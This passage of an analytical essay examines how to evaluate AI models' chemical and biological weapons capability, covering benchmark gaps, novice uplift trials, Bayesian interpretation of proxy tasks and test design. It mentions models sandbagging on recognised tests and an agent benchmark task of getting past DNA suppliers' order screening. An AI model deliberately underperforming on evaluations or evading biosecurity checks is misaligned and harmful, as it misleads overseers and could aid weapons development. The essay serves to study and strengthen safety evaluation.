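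The essay also gives the case for starting with biology. A disease can spread from person to person, so a single release might cause a pandemic. A chemical can drift or contaminate water, but it does not multiply, so the harm it does depends on how much somebody has made. With limited time and few experts, it is reasonable to test first for the danger with the worst possible outcome. Many of the relevant skills also overlap between the two fields, such as finding and interpreting papers, following a protocol and analysing data. If a model passes the biological threshold first, the resulting safeguards can cover chemistry too.

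This defence works only if biological ability is a reliable guide to chemical ability, and Gupta and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that it is not. In their study, experts rated 69% of one model's chemistry instruction as expert-level, but only 19% of its biology instruction. Different experts graded different plans in the two fields, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large. The researchers conclude that assessors must evaluate each field separately.

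Reflection's results show a mismatch in the other direction. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, the highest of 13 models and just ahead of GLM-5.2 (60.7%) and Kimi K3 (60%). On WMDP-Chem, it scored about 15 points lower than both. The models could reason before answering the pathogen questions but not the chemistry ones, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, an assessor who inferred chemistry ability from the pathogen scores alone would have rated the three models about equal.

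The complaint about chemistry is therefore well supported, although one of the essay's arguments for it fails. The essay presents the OPCW's March 2026 report as an official acknowledgement of the problem, but supports this with a commentary from November 2025, four months before the report.

Work on harmless compounds could fill much of the gap, since assessors can safely test purification, troubleshooting and modest scale-up this way. Adding more questions about dangerous chemicals would not be enough, because knowing that a compound is toxic is a different ability from planning its synthesis, working out why a reaction failed or scaling it up. Biological tests are least likely to reveal the last two abilities, because cultures and scaled-up reactions fail for different reasons.

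### The randomised trial with novices

The closest evidence from laboratory work also comes from biology. *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted laboratory tasks. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more skilled to begin with.

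In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. These percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The models gave no visible advantage, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real one. The 95% Wilson intervals are 2% to 13% for the group with AI and 3% to 14% for the other, and the data are compatible even with a doubling of the success rate.

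Averages can also hide the cases that matter most for misuse. Reflection ran a small paper-only biology trial in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's points. With so few people, chance or one participant's unusual talent could explain the result. But an attack needs only one success, and only a large trial can measure how often rare successes occur. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could compare the two models but not measure what either added.

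SecureBio and RAND analysts later read the conversations that participants in the 153-person trial had with the models, and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. This is another reason for the trial's result besides tacit knowledge, which many people would cite because a model can describe a technique but cannot practise it for the user.

If tacit knowledge was the main barrier, a better model would help only a little more, at least until it could watch the user's hands or operate the equipment. But if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, a more accurate model might produce a different result. The participants used models from mid-2025, and the leading models have improved a great deal since then. Without a comparable trial of newer models, the result is good evidence about those earlier models but much weaker evidence about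 current ones.

It is also uncertain how the result would carry over to chemistry. Biological work often involves keeping cells alive for days, and a small mistake may not show until much later. Many reactions finish within hours, and an instrument can show whether the product formed, so a novice would get faster feedback and more chances to ask the model for help. Written advice might also help more in chemistry if Danzig is right that a trained person can follow a chemical recipe more easily than grow bacteria. But a hazardous synthesis would add the difficulties of restricted materials, toxic exposure and containment.

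The trial also did not test an agent that controls a robot. The participants had to carry out the advice by hand, whereas Coscientist sent its instructions directly to a liquid handler. A trial that compared novices with and without such an agent, on benign syntheses that included purification, would be much closer to the case in question.

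## How much should benign success change a risk assessment?

A trial of novices doing benign syntheses would still leave assessors to judge what the result implies about hazardous ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what this judgment depends on. Let "transferable skill" mean enough ability to carry out the hazardous synthesis as well, given the materials. As *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) explains, the rule is:

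odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the agent has transferable skill, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. If a success is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the success shouldn't change the assessment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about attempts to get harmful output from models. A method that works on 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones provides no evidence about which kind the tester has.

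### An easy test and a hard test

The numbers in this example are invented. An assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent has transferable skill and asks it to make a well-known harmless compound. The agent would succeed 95% of the time with that skill, and 70% of the time even without it, by copying a published procedure and using solutions that people had prepared.

Of 1,000 agents in this position, 200 would have the skill, and 190 of those would succeed. Of the 800 without it, 560 would also succeed. Only 190 of the 750 successful agents have the skill, so a success should raise the assessor's estimate from 20% to about 25%. Of the 250 agents that fail, 10 have the skill, so a failure should lower the estimate to 4%.

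Suppose the assessor sets a harder benign synthesis, which agents with the skill complete 60% of the time and agents without it complete 5% of the time. Then 120 agents with the skill and 40 without it would succeed, so a success would raise the estimate to 75%.

| Test and result | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test, success | 1.36 | 25% |
| Easy test, failure | 0.17 | 4% |
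| Hard test, success | 12 | 75% |
| Hard test, failure | 0.42 | 10% |

*A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) counts a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 as one unit of evidence. On that scale, passing the hard test provides almost two units and passing the easy one about a quarter of a unit.

Easy tasks are therefore better for ruling out a skill than for establishing it. If agents without the skill pass 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a success can't exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, even if every agent with the skill passes. A failure can be much stronger evidence, because its likelihood ratio can fall almost to zero.

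In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to say in advance which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Their sample text describes a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. A model that scored lower would almost certainly lack expert-level ability, since the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that ability.

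*Safety Cases* (2024) seems to take the opposite view. It says that developers can easily demonstrate a dangerous capability by showing that a system succeeds at a range of proxy tasks, but that it is hard to demonstrate that a system lacks one, because the system might not reveal what it can do. The two views are compatible if they concern different proxies. Success is strong evidence of ability only if the proxy is about as demanding as the dangerous task.

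Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failing a proxy task rules out the dangerous ability only if the dangerous task requires the skill the proxy tests. Failure would not rule it out if there were an unexpected way to do the dangerous task without that skill. ChemCrow's plan for atorvastatin is a harmless example of such an alternative, since it avoided most of the difficult chemistry by buying a nearly finished compound.

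In the example, eight easy successes in a row would raise the estimate to 74%, about as much as one success on the hard test, but only if each counted as separate evidence. Easy successes usually share an explanation. An agent that can copy one published procedure can probably copy eight, and ChemCrow's three catalysts all came from the same reaction.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. A success on the hard test would raise an estimate from 5% to 39%, or from 50% to 92%, so two assessors who agree about the test may still disagree about the agent. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for judging safety arguments, suggests that people often find it easier to estimate how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than how likely the claim is given the evidence. Two reviewers tried this approach in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*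 (2026). They found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". For chemistry agents, too, the rule is more useful for finding weaknesses in a test than for producing an exact probability.

### When a failure misleads

The 4% figure assumes that an agent with transferable skill would almost never fail the easy test. Suppose instead that poor prompting cut the success rates to 50% for agents with the skill and 40% for agents without it. A failure would then lower the estimate only from 20% to 17%.

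Weak tools can have the same effect. GLM-5.3's score on the *Crucible* chemistry benchmark fell by more than half when it had to work without tools. The way an agent receives feedback also matters. In *ABC-Bench*, a benchmark of biological tasks, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that a model writing programs for a liquid handler did better with a real robot than in a simulator. In the laboratory, a person returned every error message until the program ran, whereas in the simulation the model did not always check its own work. Anyone who saw only the simulated failures would have underestimated the model.

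A model may also fail because it refuses or because it recognises a test and deliberately does badly (sandbagging). *Safety Cases* recommends that testers do the proxy tasks themselves and train the model further on these demonstrations. If the model still fails, lack of ability becomes a more likely explanation. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators may need a version without safety training, even if the public can use only a monitored version.

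Even when a test is well run, its result applies only to the model tested. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, note that large studies with people can take months, while developers release new models much faster. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a partial remedy called a safety buffer, in which a developer acts once a model is within a set distance, measured in months or computing power, of a dangerous threshold. A result therefore stays useful for longer if the model failed the test by a wide margin than if it failed narrowly.

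A few failures also can't rule out occasional success. Kaur calculates that if a system causes harm in either 1% or 0.5% of trials, 138 trials without harm would halve the odds that the rate is 1%, and 458 would cut those odds to a tenth. The same arithmetic applies to failed syntheses, and few laboratories have the resources to run hundreds of them for each new model.

### What a better test needs

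A designer can make success more informative by lowering the pass rate without transferable skill or raising it with the skill. The first has far more scope. In the easy test, cutting the pass rate without the skill from 70% to 7% would multiply the likelihood ratio by ten, while raising the rate with the skill from 95% to 100% would increase it by only 5%. Most of the requirements for a better test therefore remove other ways of passing:

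| Requirement | Other explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| Chemists match the difficulty to the hazardous case, skill by skill | The benign task was easier or needed different skills |
| The target has no published procedure | The agent copied or remembered one |
| The testers record all human help | People did the difficult part |
| The testers compare the agent with its tools alone | The tools supplied the ability |
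| Analysts check products without knowing which samples should contain the target | They saw what they expected to see |
| The testers repeat the runs | The result was luck |

Matching the benign task to the hazardous one is the hardest requirement. General difficulty is a poor guide, since two syntheses of the same length may fail for different reasons. Chemists would have to compare the tasks stage by stage, because skills such as programming a robot carry over much better than purification or repairing failures. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) separates the choice of tasks from the choice of pass mark and suggests that outsiders check the tasks. Even a well-chosen synthesis would mislead assessors if an agent could pass by producing a trace of impure product when the hazardous case required far more.

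Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival. Kaur notes that a surrogate supports claims about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. Researchers can check this in patients, but nobody can responsibly have AI agents make chemical weapons to check whether success at benign syntheses predicts success at hazardous ones.

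Vaccaro and colleagues propose a partial check. Researchers would measure how similar tasks are on several dimensions, then test whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. They suggest a minimum R² above 0.25 on new data, a modest standard that could leave almost three-quarters of the variation in results unexplained. Chemists could run this test using only benign syntheses. If success at one benign synthesis did not predict success at a harder benign one, there would be little reason to think it predicted success at a hazardous one.

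An agent cannot simply copy a published procedure if the target has none, but the chemistry should not be so unusual that testers learn little from a failure. A new compound that requires several established reactions, with purification between them, would test planning and execution without requiring the agent to discover new chemistry. The testers would also have to search for closely related compounds, since an agent may need to change only one ingredient in a known procedure.

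A record of human help includes every hint, repair and prepared solution. If an expert suggests why a reaction failed, the rest of the run is evidence of what the agent can do with expert help.

The ChemCrow study lacks a comparison with people using the tools directly. If people did equally well with and without the agent, it would add little for those users. The combined system could still be dangerous, since a malicious user doesn't care whether the ability comes from the model or its tools.

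Blind checking would also guard against the kind of mistake at issue in the A-Lab dispute. Analysts could receive coded samples, some containing only starting materials or a similar compound. If their method detected the target in those samples, researchers would know that it can give false positives before anyone used it to judge the agent.

A perfect record over a few runs is weak evidence of a high success rate. The lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval is 44% for three successes in three runs and 72% for ten in ten. The runs should also use different targets, because repeating the same synthesis ten times mainly measures how reliable the equipment is.

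### Trials with novices

Commentators on AI safety have proposed a baseline trial in which people with little or no chemical training try to make a harmless compound, such as ibuprofen, with equipment and an AI system. Researchers would measure how success changes with the model and the difficulty of the task, and compare the saved conversations with what people can get from models about dangerous compounds. The trial would help show how much advice a beginner needs, which can't be judged from the amount of chemical information in a model's answers.

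Ibuprofen would be an easy test because its synthesis is already published. The trial would also need a comparison group that works without AI, and both groups would need close supervision, because solvents and heating can be dangerous for beginners even when the product is harmless.

A small biology study shows how hard such a trial is to design. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four with AI and three without it, although the description of that attempt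 accounts for only two of the three successes without AI.

Either total is too high for the researchers' purpose. They argue that a good task should be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance. A task is "resolving" if almost nobody can complete it without AI, since AI can add little to a task that most people can already do. They judged their own task poor on this criterion, but cautioned that experts had helped participants who got stuck. To make a task harder, they suggest limiting the time, leaving out some materials or mislabelling samples. In chemistry, a hidden but harmless fault of this kind would test troubleshooting, which ordinary demonstrations mostly omit.

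A trial can also miss a difference if the task is so hard that almost everyone fails even with AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that only about 6% of participants in the 153-person biology trial completed all three core tasks. Success rates on the individual tasks were nearer 50%, which made differences easier to detect, but those tasks were less direct proxies for finishing the whole sequence.

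The number of people needed shows why. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. For success rates p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, a standard approximation gives:

people per group ≈ 13 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 76 people per group, roughly the size of the biology trial. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 715 per group, while a doubling from 30% to 60% takes only 65. Splitting the task into stages, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, gets some of the advantages of both designs. For example, testers could give a standard mixture to anyone whose reaction had failed, so that everyone could attempt the purification stage of a difficult synthesis. The trial could then measure each stage well and still report how many people completed the whole synthesis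 unaided.

### ABC-Bench and other paired tests

Biology also has a design that puts benign and dual-use tasks side by side. *ABC-Bench* asks agents to program a liquid handler to join pieces of DNA, to design such pieces for a standard assembly technique, and to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The last task is plainly dual-use, and it has no published procedure. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues tested eight models ten times on each task and gave partial credit:

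| Task | Human experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Program the liquid handler | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| Design DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Get past order checks | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78, for the four models that mostly answered |

Success on the ordinary tasks did not reliably predict success on the dual-use task. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored almost the same on designing DNA pieces (0.96 and 0.94), but Gemini scored twice as high on the dual-use task (0.78 against 0.39). Their scores on programming the liquid handler (0.51 and 1.00) matched the dual-use ranking, but four usable models are too few to tell whether that task is a better proxy or the match is a coincidence. Three of the other models refused the dual-use task every time and one refused over 90% of the time, so their scores on it don't measure their ability.

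The experts' low scores should also be interpreted with caution. The experts had up to five hours per task and had to solve the problems by writing code, although biologists would normally use dedicated software for some of this work. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues acknowledge that this format may have understated what the experts could do.

The team also ran the robot task three times in a real laboratory, using programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. An outside company sequenced the DNA and confirmed that all three runs had assembled it correctly. The human help is unusually well documented. A person supplied the instructions from a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's deck, the positions of the materials and the initial DNA concentrations, then passed on error messages. The model calculated the volumes and corrected its code. By the requirements above, the experiment does well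 on recorded help and independent checking, but poorly on novelty and repetition.

Chemists could use the same pairing without a dangerous synthesis. An agent could carry out two benign syntheses in the laboratory, an easy one and a harder one that chemists had matched to the hazardous case. Separate paper exercises could test whether the agent's planning ability carries over to controlled compounds, with specialists reviewing the answers in private.

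Other paired tests mainly measure how agents respond to risky requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) combines 61 routine biology tasks with 46 that conceal a hazard, and scores both performance and refusal. Filters that acted before the agent began to reason caused most of the refusals. The refusal test in *onepot-Bench 0* covers 282 molecules in six categories from benign to banned. Such tests can show whether a safeguard distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones, but, as with the eleven requests to Coscientist, a refusal does not show whether the agent could have completed the task.

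### Whether a close match is itself dangerous

A test that closely resembled a hazardous synthesis could help people who want to carry one out. The list of matched skills would show what the synthesis requires, and readers might learn how to do it from the records of a successful run. This is a serious objection to publishing such a test in full, but a weaker objection to running it.

Matching skills instead of structures or reactions reduces the danger. Chemists can require purification between steps or recovery from a failed reaction without choosing a compound that resembles a controlled one. Testers can also keep details private. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues withheld the prompt for their dual-use task, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a national AI security institute, which would publish a statement about them. Outsiders would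 have to trust that body's judgment of how good the match was.

A looser match makes the test somewhat less accurate. If agents without transferable skill passed 20% of the time instead of 5%, a success on the hard test would raise the estimate to 43% instead of 75%. That is still far more informative than a success on the easy test, so a designer can make the test somewhat less similar for safety and keep much of the benefit.

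### Access to materials

Benign syntheses do not test access to controlled materials, even when chemists closely match the skills required to those of a hazardous synthesis, so the estimates in the example cover only ability. More skill would multiply the risk even if success remained unlikely, as in the earlier example of a project with a 2% chance of obtaining its materials.

An assessor therefore needs separate evidence about suppliers, licences and the people who already have access. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues list buying materials among the capabilities relevant to biosecurity, but *ABC-Bench* does not yet test it. A test of whether an agent can buy chemicals would provide as much evidence about the suppliers as about the agent, and so would a test of a cloud laboratory's screening.
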